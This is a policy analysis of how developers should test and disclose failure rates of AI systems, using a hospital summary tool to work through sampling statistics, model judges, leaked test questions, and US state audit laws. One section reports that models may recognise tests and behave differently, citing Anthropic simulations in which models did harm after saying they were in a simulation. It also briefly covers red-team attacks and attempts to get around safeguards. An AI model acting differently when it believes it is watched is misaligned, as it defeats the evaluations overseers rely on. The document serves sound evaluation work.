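| Scoring | The marking rules, and who or what applied them | Markers may count different errors |

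The mix of inputs can affect a system's failure rate more than the choice of product does. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of the models' references to past cases were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes. At those rates, a test in which four-fifths of the references were to statutes would give an overall hallucination rate of 25%, and one in which four-fifths were to cases would give 56%.

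A hospital can correct for this before buying the system if the developer reports a separate failure rate for each type of record. Suppose the summary system fails on 10% of records that contain scanned letters and 1% of the others. In the developer's test, one record in nine contains scanned letters, so the overall rate is 2%. At a hospital where 40% of records contain them, the expected rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1%, or 4.6%, which means 46 faulty drafts a day instead of 20.

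Test results also depend on who asks the questions. Das and colleagues found that questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally led to fewer hallucinations than those written from a citizen's or an official's. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without a lawyer often use everyday terms or start from a mistaken idea of the law, and that a model may build its answer on the mistake. The paper offers this as a plausible concern but doesn't measure it. Still, a developer that tests a public legal chatbot only with lawyers' questions will probably overstate its accuracy for the public.

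Language can have a larger effect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a Slovenian common-sense test on which several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect. It also reports that every model in one set of safety tests did worse when testers tried to get around its safeguards. Developers should therefore report failure rates under attack separately from the ordinary failure rate, since an average of the two would not accurately describe either condition.

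Repeated runs are necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test records each have a one in five chance of producing a faulty draft, and the rest never do. A single run would produce about 20 faulty drafts, a rate of 2%, even though 10% of patients are exposed to the risk. A developer that ran every record five times and kept the best draft could report a rate close to zero.

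The scoring method can reverse a ranking. Under the first method used in the study by Das and colleagues, GPT-5 did much worse on the GDPR with E5 than with BM25. A second method, meant to count only claims that the evidence contradicted, flagged 5.3% of answers with E5 and 10.7% with BM25. The second method is supposed to be stricter about what counts as a hallucination, yet on the civil code it flagged more of GPT-5's answers with BM25 than the first method did. The two methods evidently label claims differently, so neither method's figures are much use unless the method is reported with them.

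People are also likely to keep doing some of the scoring. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* quotes Vals AI's Waters, who expects evaluation to become more automated but says there will never be "a pure automated answer".

### How wording changes results

The AI Index also reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%, on KaBLE, a benchmark that tests whether models can distinguish belief from knowledge. Many readers have misunderstood these figures. The chapter's highlights give them directly after hallucination rates of 22% to 94% for 26 models, as if they all came from one benchmark, but the hallucination rates come from AA-Omniscience.

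The United Nations University repeated the mistake on its website. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) went further, treating the drops as evidence that a model's accuracy can collapse "depending on evaluation framing" and that any output might therefore be confidently wrong.

The original study measured something narrower. In an early version, *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) asked models questions like "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is always yes, even if *p* is false, but models often corrected the false claim instead of acknowledging the belief. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release about the published study, newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief belonged to someone else, such as "Mary", their accuracy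 fell by only 1.6%. The drop for GPT-4o therefore doesn't mean that it gets a third of its facts wrong.

Accuracy also depends on how the belief is worded. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on the same 1,000 statements with 18 phrasings. When the statement began "I vaguely remember", the models were 50 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. With "I believe", the gap was 28 points. With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points less accurate on true claims than on false ones.

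Telling the models not to check facts largely fixed the problem. Accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four phrasings such as "I believe" and "I think". When the researchers told the models to check facts, accuracy fell to 37.2%. So the models could mostly do the task but had treated it as fact-checking. The researchers didn't test the leading closed models or conversations of more than one turn, so the effect may be smaller or larger in current products.

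This matters to the hospital because patients' records contain many beliefs. A note may say that a patient thinks she had a reaction to penicillin as a child, although a later test found no allergy. The summary should report both her belief and the test result. A system that omits the belief because it is false loses information a doctor might want, and one that lists the allergy as established misstates the record. The developer should include such notes in its tests. It should also test with the exact instructions the product will use, since a single sentence can change accuracy by more than 30 points.

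### Leaked and private test questions

If test questions and answers are online, a developer may collect them with its other training data, perhaps by accident. The model can then recall the answers, and its score will overstate how well it handles new questions. The usual remedy is to keep some questions private and compare the model's results on the public and private questions.

Artificial Analysis made this comparison for 86 models when it launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. On a net score from −100 to 100, models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, so hardly any model could have done much better on one set than on the other. Leaks therefore don't seem to have inflated the public scores. But they could still do so later, and the result applies only to this benchmark, so test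 organisers should keep repeating the comparison.

The same launch shows why a disclosure should name the version of the test. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed.

If test questions stay private, outsiders can't check whether they are fair or whether the marking is right. Vals AI published the questions and answers from its legal research test, which lets lawyers dispute them but makes them less useful for testing future models. A regulator could get most of both benefits by publishing a sample, keeping the rest private and replacing some questions every year.

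Patient records rarely appear online, but test answers can still leak into the development data. If a developer improves its system using a patient's earlier records and then tests it on her later ones, many of her diagnoses will appear in both sets. The developer should put all of a patient's records in either the development set or the test set.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. The signs might be a patient's implausible name, or records that all require exactly the skill being measured. If the model is more careful when it detects such signs, the developer will measure a lower failure rate than the hospital will see in use.

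The 2026 evidence suggests that recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour worse. In Anthropic's simulations of its security incidents, the two newer models did harm only after stating that they were in a simulation. They might have behaved better if they had thought the targets were real, so the measured rate of about 30% may overstate the rate in real use. In the incidents themselves, however, the models discounted evidence that their targets were real.

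Such results would be hard to convert into a correction for a medical summary system, because nobody has shown that models summarise records differently when they detect signs of a test. But the developer could check for the effect with little extra work by running the same 1,000 records twice, once with an added sentence saying that this is an evaluation. If the failure rate were 1% with the sentence and 2% without it, the hospital should distrust any test that the model could easily recognise.

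Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, since the model might have identified both runs as tests. The developer should use real past records, with names replaced by plausible ones, and send them through the same software clinicians use. Once the system is in service, the developer could also compare the test result with the result from a random sample of ordinary drafts. A large gap could mean that the model had identified the test or that the test records were unrepresentative, and either would be a reason not to rely on the disclosed rate.

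### The value judgements in a performance test

Even an honest and competent tester has to make choices that statistics can't settle. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate level of accuracy" and identifies four such choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what level is good enough.

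One app that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, claimed 99.8% accuracy. If two people in 1,000 have melanoma, software that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99.8% of the time but misses both cancers. Software that finds both but also sends 50 healthy people to a specialist is only 95% accurate, though most people would prefer it. Whenever a developer chooses a metric for such software, it decides, knowingly or not, how many needless appointments one earlier diagnosis is worth, which is partly a moral question.

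Choosing test data involves similar judgements. A developer may want its test set to have the right proportions of each sex, ethnic group and age group. Matching every combination of these requires a huge dataset, so developers often match each characteristic separately. The set may then contain the right numbers of women and of Black patients but very few Black women, and a high failure rate among them could go unnoticed.

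How well the software must perform depends on how the hospital will use it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software replacing a dermatologist's check-ups would have to outperform dermatologists, while software that supplements visits to a family doctor might be useful at a lower standard. They conclude that uniform metrics and thresholds can't work across all the uses the AI Act covers.

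That conclusion seems right for the Act as a whole, but a common metric could still work for one kind of product. Summary systems for hospitals have much the same purpose and make similar mistakes. A disclosure rule also avoids the hardest of the four choices, because each hospital decides what failure rate it will accept. The rule can't avoid the other three, so the developer should explain them to the hospital as well as in the technical documentation it keeps for the authorities.

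### National, sector and local tests

A single national test for all high-risk AI would measure little that a particular buyer needs to know, though it would be easy to administer and would give every product a comparable score. As the AI Index points out, a fairness measure that works for a hiring tool may not suit a tool for diagnosing patients. Even a test for a single profession may be too broad. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the reliability of a legal answer depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the court, so an answer that is right in one state can be wrong in another.

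Tests for particular sectors are already common. Stanford HAI reports scores of 60% to 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, with as little as three points between the top 15 models on each. With gaps this small, a buyer would probably learn more from testing the products built on these models. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark with 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas, and lists an open benchmark on long, fragmented medical records. Both are closer to professional work than general-knowledge questions are, but a benchmark that runs models in its own software doesn't test the product a hospital would buy.

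A shared test for summary systems, like the one for fuel economy, could use a private set of records from several hospitals. Developers would probably tune their products to the test, as car makers did, which is another reason to replace some of the records each year.

A sector test can't show how the system will perform with one hospital's records and staff. The hospital in the earlier example, where 40% of records contain scanned letters, could have more than twice the average failure rate. Before clinicians use the system, the hospital could run it on a sample of its own past records, keep the drafts out of patients' files, and have staff check the drafts against those records. It could also insert known errors into some drafts to measure how many its reviewers catch, which no developer can do for it.

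The AI Act requires deployers to monitor how high-risk systems perform, but only once the systems are in use. Testing a system locally first would find some problems before they could affect a patient. Large hospitals can probably run such a test, but a clinic with two doctors can't spend weeks comparing drafts with records. A rule could make the developer provide test instructions and scoring sheets, and let small clinics rely on results from a similar clinic that uses the same version and set-up. If even that is too much, the clinic should at least count how many of its records belong to the types for which the developer reported the most failures.

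## How many tests does a claimed failure rate need?

The number of tests a developer needs depends mainly on how low a failure rate it wants to claim. Experts who check 400 of the hospital's summaries can estimate a failure rate of about 2%, though not very precisely. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a failure. Both sample sizes rise if many summaries concern the same patients or if an imperfect model judge marks them.

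### When a test finds no failures

Suppose experts check 300 summaries and find no invented diagnoses. The system may still invent them. If it did so in 1% of summaries, the chance of 300 clean ones in a row would be about 5%, and a higher rate would make that chance smaller. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

After *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit *p* on the failure rate solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. The last column of the table assumes an expert needs five minutes per summary.

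| Claimed maximum rate | Clean summaries needed | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

The last row is the rate that Pieces Technologies advertised for severe hallucinations before its settlement with Texas. Checking the 300,000 summaries needed to support it would be a year's work for about 15 people. A single failure would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in 100,000, and the developer would then need about 474,000 summaries in total to support its claim. The system's true failure rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate were 1 in 200,000, the system would complete 300,000 summaries without a failure only 22% of the time.

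Smaller tests are still useful for detecting common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of one widely cited safety benchmark. A model that failed 1% of the time would have a 0.5% chance of completing the test without a failure. That chance rises to 59% for a model that failed once in 1,000 times, and to 95% for one that failed once in 10,000 times. A test with no failures is therefore strong evidence against a 1% failure rate, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000.

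Testers can learn more from each attempt by trying to provoke the failure. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an expert's attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on an acceptable one. If the attack doesn't work, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 without a failure, if the unsafe model failed on one in 1,000 and the acceptable one on one in 2,000. But if the attack also worked 85% of the time on acceptable models, one unsuccessful attack would reduce the odds by only a third. The developer of the summary system could test it this way with records that mention an allergy only in a scanned letter, though the result wouldn't be a failure rate for ordinary use.

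Drug-safety specialists also use the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. If nobody in a trial of 1,100 people has a particular reaction, the rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 370, even if the true rate is one in a million. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such results to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked as well as how many patients they studied. If a reviewer reads 300 summaries without opening the patients' records, finding no invented diagnoses is almost no evidence that the summaries contain none.

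### The interval around a 2% rate

If experts find 8 faulty summaries in 400, the measured rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0% to 3.9%. At 1,000 summaries a day, the hospital should expect about 10 to 39 faulty drafts daily. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that 95% means that if researchers repeated the study many times in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

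| Faulty summaries found | 95% interval | Faulty drafts a day | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.4% to 10.5% | 4 to 105 | 4 hours |
| 8 in 400 | 1.0% to 3.9% | 10 to 39 | 33 hours |
| 80 in 4,000 | 1.6% to 2.5% | 16 to 25 | 333 hours |
| 200 in 10,000 | 1.7% to 2.3% | 17 to 23 | 833 hours |

All four tests measured a rate of 2%. The first is nearly useless to the hospital, and the last is probably more precise than it needs. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many summaries.

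The choice of formula matters when failures are rare. If a test of 50 summaries finds no failures, the simplest textbook formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which would mean the system never fails. Bootstrapping, a common method that repeatedly draws new samples from the test results, gives the same interval because those samples contain no failures either. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrapping for tests with fewer than 100 items. The table uses Wilson's formula, which avoids this problem.

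Comparing two products takes more tests. If a competitor's system had 16 faulty summaries in 400, its measured rate would be twice as high, but the difference could be due to chance. Kaur calculates that testers need about 4,670 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. Running both products on the same records helps, because some records are harder than others for any system.

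These intervals also assume that the hospital wants to know the failure rate for all records like those in the test, not only for the test itself. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate these two rates in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for NIST, the US standards agency. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises their work, the interval for the wider population is larger, and two models can differ clearly on a fixed set of questions without differing clearly in that population. The hospital needs the larger interval because its own patients were not in the test.

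### Related records and small groups

The formulas so far treat every summary as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 400 summaries come from only 40 patients, with ten summaries each. If the system misreads a patient's old scanned letter once, it will probably misread it again, so the tenth summary adds less information than the first.

Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of summaries per patient and *ρ* measures how alike the results for one patient are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten summaries per patient and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 400 summaries give about as much information as 210 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 0.8% to 4.9%, or 8 to 49 faulty drafts a day. If *ρ* were 0.5, the 400 summaries would give only as much information as 73 independent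 ones.

The effect can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) describes a test of models that recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. A model that got one question about a rule right usually got the others right too, so thousands of questions gave only about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this raised the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the differences between the closest top models were no longer statistically significant.

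Repeated runs cause the same problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its old Claude 2 model, which gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. The company had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers could estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

A test may also contain too few records from a small group to reveal a high failure rate there. Suppose 10 of the 400 test records are partly in Spanish, and the system fails on 11% of such records in the long run. The test has a 31% chance of finding no failures among them. The developer could then truthfully report "no failures in Spanish-language records", although ten clean results are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

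Testing more records at random is an inefficient way to fix this, because only one in 40 would be in Spanish. The developer should instead test extra records from each group that matters, then weight the groups by their real shares when it calculates the average. If 300 Spanish-language records produced no failures, the upper limit on that group's failure rate would fall to 1%.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

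A model judge can mark 300,000 summaries cheaply, but the share it flags is not the failure rate. Suppose the judge flags 5% of summaries, and a comparison with human experts shows that it catches 80% of faulty summaries and clears 97% of good ones. If *t* is the true failure rate, the flagged share consists of correct flags and false alarms:

0.05 = 0.80*t* + 0.03(1 − *t*)

Solving this gives *t* = (0.05 − 0.03) / 0.77, or about 2.6%. Out of 1,000 summaries, 26 would be faulty and the judge would flag 21 of them, along with 29 good ones.

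The result is very sensitive to the judge's own error rates, as the table shows for a judge that flags 5%.

| Faulty summaries caught | Good summaries cleared | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 2.6% |
| 70% | 97% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 97% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 98% | 3.8% |
| 80% | 96% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 95% | 0% |

A ten-point change in the share of bad summaries caught makes little difference to the estimated failure rate, but a one-point change in the share of good summaries cleared can halve it. Nearly all the summaries are good, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many flags.

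The developer must therefore measure the judge's accuracy carefully. If experts check 200 good summaries and the judge clears 194, the measured share is 97%, with an interval from about 93.6% to 98.6%. The correction gives a failure rate of 4.6% at the top of that range and a number below zero at the bottom. Having the judge mark another million summaries wouldn't narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the 200 that experts checked.

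It may be better for people to do all the marking. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise answer than the same number of human checks used directly. By their formula, if the true failure rate is 2%, the judge has to be right more than 98% of the time on both faulty and good summaries. The judge in the example isn't that accurate, so the developer would do better to have its experts mark a random sample of summaries and publish that result. Judges are more useful when failures are common, but none of the seven that Lee and colleagues tried on one set of human preferences was good enough to beat direct human marking, though one was on an easier set.

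For very rare failures, a judge can be a useful filter. The developer could run it on 375,000 summaries and have experts check only those it flags. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the experts would read about 11,000 summaries, which would take about 940 hours instead of 25,000. If they found no severe hallucinations, and the judge catches 80% of such errors, the result would support a claimed rate of less than 1 in 100,000. The developer would have to prove that the judge catches 80% of severe hallucinations in particular, perhaps by planting some in good drafts, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

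A judge that misses most failures can make a bad system look perfect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in AI agents that handle transactions. In one case the judge flagged nothing, so its result could not be corrected for the defects it missed. As a rough illustration, the paper estimates that if such a judge flagged 10% of items, the true share with defects could be 29% to 56%.

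Arawjo's simulations suggest that close agreement with people isn't enough to defend a judge, though developers often cite it. For many measures of agreement, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A judge can agree with people on most answers and still slightly favour longer or more confident ones, which tilts a comparison towards whichever product writes that way. Using several judges that agree with each other is no safer, because they may share a bias, as DeShong and colleagues point out.

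Arawjo and Lee et al. recommend different corrections for the judge's errors. Arawjo's method measures the average gap between human and judge scores on a small sample and adjusts the full result by that amount. Lee et al. show that this can go wrong if failures are more common in the sample than in the full test. Their own method still works in that case as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both, so it is safer for a developer that calibrates its judge on a collection of known failures. If the developer draws the human-checked sample at random from the test, either method should work.

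### Picking the best of many results

All of this assumes the developer reports the test it set out to run. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 2%, and the developer tests it on a dozen separate sets of 400 records. There is a 71% chance that at least one set will show a rate of 1% or lower. If the developer publishes only that set, its count and interval will be correct, but the hospital will get about twice as many faulty drafts as it expects.

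The same thing happens when a developer picks the most flattering of several measures, judges or rules for excluding records. The remedy, as with drug trials, is for the developer to file a dated plan before the test. The plan should name one main measure, the number of records, the judge, the marking instructions and the exclusions. The developer can report other results if it labels them as additional.

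*MERCI Cards* (2026), which proposes a reporting form for AI in high-stakes uses, asks developers to set pass marks before they see any scores. The paper acknowledges that its own example did not set them in advance. If the pass mark had been 0.80 on every measure, the example system would have failed two.

Developers should be free to adjust their tests as they learn, as long as they then run the final version on records they haven't used before. Otherwise they may be fitting the product, or the test, to the quirks of 400 particular records.

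### How AI evaluations handle uncertainty now

Most published AI tests fall well short of these standards. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 17.1% chose any of their questions at random, although the usual confidence intervals depend on random sampling.

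More recent work in narrower fields looks better, but still not good. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that 12 of 27 papers on one class of model gave neither uncertainty intervals nor significance tests for their main results. At least seven changed the design, measure or threshold after evaluating the model, and one improved its main score from 0.576 to 0.797 by repeatedly redesigning the input. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes an informal search of psychology articles that used language models to classify text; fewer than half of the articles reported any uncertainty.

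*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. About 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, and none of the benchmarks had a recorded link to a plan registered in advance. Where a developer and an outsider had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of those details on average and the developers supplied none. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the comparison didn't account for sample size.

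Developers' own safety reports seem no better. In a preliminary review of nine of them, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outputs and tests. These studies mostly cover research benchmarks and public model reports, so a medical software company may keep better records than it publishes.

Cost can't explain much of this, because a developer that has run a test already knows its counts, and free software such as Arawjo's can calculate the intervals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a voluntary standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, already requires a measure of uncertainty as a minimum. *Best Practice* (2026), voluntary guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends that evaluators check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample.

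### The minimum a rule should require

A disclosure rule should require the following for every failure rate:

- the number of failures and the number of tests, with a statement of what counts as one test
- the number of separate patients or other sources behind those tests
- a 95% interval that allows for related records, and the method used to calculate it
- the same figures for each important group, even if the interval is very wide
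- for a model judge, the shares of faulty and good outputs it classified correctly, the number of human checks behind each share, and the corrected rate
- the plan filed before the test, and the results of every test run under it.

The rule should also forbid any claim stronger than the sample allows. A developer could advertise "below 1 in 1,000" only if the upper limit of its interval was below 1 in 1,000. This would work better than a fixed minimum sample size, which would be too small for some claims and needlessly large for others. A small company that could afford to check only 300 summaries could still sell its product. If it found no invented diagnoses, it would have to state that the true rate could be as high as 1%, and the hospital could decide whether to risk up to ten invented diagnoses a day.

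## Who should receive the disclosure, who should check it, and when must it be updated?

A regulator needs the full test file, the hospital needs to know the system's limits in daily work, and patients need a few plain sentences. The developer should draw all three from the same results. Someone other than the developer should check at least a sample of those results, though most AI laws don't yet require this. The developer should update the disclosure whenever the product, its use or its failure rate changes enough to make the old figures misleading.

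### Three versions of one disclosure

Lawmakers often write disclosure rules for a single reader. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), California requires developers to publish reports on frontier models, while the EU's AI Act imposes similar duties but has developers send the information directly to regulators. A regulator can't verify a paragraph on a website without the evidence behind it, but a clinician won't read that evidence if it consists of a thousand marked drafts.

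The table shows what each reader might receive about the invented test in which the summary system drafted 1,000 summaries from 1,050 records.

| Reader | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| Regulator | The plan filed before the test, all 1,000 drafts with the anonymised records behind them, every marker's decisions, the results of any abandoned tests, and the exact version and instructions |
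| Hospital | 20 of 1,000 drafts invented a diagnosis or omitted an allergy (95% interval 1.3% to 3.1%). The rate was 10% for records with scanned letters and 1% for the rest. Reviewers caught 14 of the 20 faulty drafts. The system declined 50 records. |
| Public | The system's purpose, its main failures in everyday words, and whom to tell about an error |

The public statement could read: "This software drafts summaries of patients' records. In tests, about 1 draft in 50 listed an illness the record did not support or left out an allergy. A clinician should check every draft. If your summary looks wrong, tell the ward." Draft rules from the Colorado Department of Law would be a good model for the style. They would require deployers' notices to avoid jargon, work on small screens and with accessibility tools, and appear in the languages the deployer ordinarily uses.

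The hospital's version of the disclosure is for both the manager who buys the system and the clinicians who use it, but the manager will probably file it where no clinician sees it. The developer should therefore show the system's most important limit on screen. For example, when a record contains a scanned letter, the draft could include a reminder for the clinician to check the letter for allergies.

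A developer that produces three documents may also contradict itself between them. Illinois's frontier-model law, *Public Act 104-0538*, requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can verify claims more easily. If the documents shared a format, a regulator's software could check whether the "1 in 50" figure on the website matches the test file.

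### What suppliers must pass on

The summary system's developer may not know everything the hospital needs, because another company trained the language model. Colorado's draft Rule 4.2 tries to solve this problem by regulating the "midstream developer", a company that builds someone else's covered technology into its own product. This company must reasonably obtain the documentation that the first developer wrote under the act, then make all of it available to its customers.

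That works only if the first developer had to write documentation, and the maker of a general-purpose model could say that it never marketed or configured the model for significant decisions about people. The draft's own example is a company that builds on other firms' language models. Such a company has to obtain those firms' documentation only "to the extent possible", so it could comply and still have nothing to pass on. The August draft also seems to cite the wrong section of the act, the one on adverse decisions instead of the one on developers' duties.

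A hospital wouldn't gain much from a thick file on the underlying model. It needs to know how the model's weaknesses affect patient summaries, and only the product's developer can test that. It would be more useful to require the model's maker to warn product developers before it changes or withdraws a version, so that they can repeat their tests in time. The model's maker should also hear about weaknesses the hospital finds.

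### What a developer may keep secret

Draft Rule 5.3 lets a developer withhold information only if it is a trade secret or another law protects it. The developer must cite the legal ground for withholding it. A developer that relies on trade secrecy must still provide enough information to meet the act's requirements, in a form that doesn't reveal the secret.

The developer of the summary system could reasonably withhold the exact instructions it gives the model, since a competitor could easily copy them. It could still tell the hospital that the instructions direct the model to write "not found" when a record doesn't mention allergies. Withholding a failure rate is much harder to justify, because it would deny the hospital the "accurate expectations" that the draft rules require.

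The weakness is that the developer first decides what is secret, and nobody else necessarily sees the original. Illinois is stricter. A frontier developer there may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must generally describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Its auditor can read that version. A disclosure rule could combine the two approaches, giving the hospital a usable substitute for the secret information and having an outsider check that it needed protection.

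### Four ways to check a statement

| Method | What it is good at catching | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration by the developer | Careless statements, if a named person must sign | The developer marks its own work |
| Sampling by a regulator | Faulty drafts that the developer marked as good | Records that the developer picked because they were easy |
| An accredited auditor | Unreported tests and ignored procedures | The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor |
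| Repeat testing by government | Easy records, and products tuned to the developer's own test | Cost, and the need for a private set of records |

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, relies mostly on self-declaration. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that companies hold much of the expertise, and that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. Government bodies are meant to verify what the companies say, but this verification is still rather weak, since Singer, Bateman and colleagues also conclude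 that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The case for trusting the company is weaker for a medical summary than for a frontier model, because any competent doctor can compare a summary with the patient's record, while few people can judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

This check also takes little time. Suppose the developer reports 20 faulty drafts and passes the other 980, and a regulator's doctors re-mark 100 of those it passed. If the developer had wrongly passed 3% of the 980, the doctors would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty draft. At five minutes a draft, they would need a little over eight hours.

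Re-marking can't reveal whether the developer chose easy records. To check that, the government would have to run the product on its own records. Marking 1,000 drafts takes about 83 hours, so testing 20 competing products would take one person about a year. A national regulator could manage that, though perhaps not after every update. It would probably be most practical for the regulator to require a signed declaration and re-mark a sample for every product, then repeat the test on its own records for products that it picks at random or that attract complaints.

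### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. From January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift away from relying on companies' own accounts of their compliance.

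The act gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary material. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must describe its methods, conflicts of interest and any important deviations from the law, and a lead auditor must sign the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

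These protections are sensible, but the auditor checks whether the company complied with the act and doesn't have to repeat any tests. Under a similar rule for the summary system, an auditor could confirm that the developer had filed a test report and followed its procedures without comparing a draft with a record. A failure-mode rule would need to state that the audit includes re-marking the results. The ban on result-based fees also leaves auditors under commercial pressure, because a developer can hire a friendlier one the following year. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning the auditor and billing the developer.

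California has taken a voluntary approach. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with a companion law, AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors. The final text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems' risks. Applicants must tell the agency which benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and the agency must have procedures for suspending organisations that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest.

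No company has to hire an auditor, and a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive if the system later hurts someone. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if its system had a certificate. The legislature was probably wise to drop that presumption while nobody has agreed what a good audit looks like, but companies now have much less reason to volunteer.

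The lack of a standard could also be a problem in Illinois, where the act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that Newsom had asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether California should define an adequate AI audit. More than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. A summary system would be easier to audit than a general-purpose model because the auditor could work from one defined task and an agreed marking scheme.

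### When the developer must update the statement

State laws leave much of the decision about when to update a disclosure to the company. According to Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025), SB 53 makes large developers explain in their own frameworks what triggers an update and when they consider a model "substantially modified" enough to need a new report. A developer could set that threshold very high, so a disclosure rule should list the triggers itself.

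| Trigger | Example | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| New version | A different language model or rewritten instructions | Repeat the test and send the new figures before the update goes live |
| New use | Clinicians start sending the drafts to patients as letters | Test that use, or state that it is untested |
| Changed inputs | The share of records with scanned letters rises from 11% to 40% | Recalculate the rate for that hospital within 30 days |
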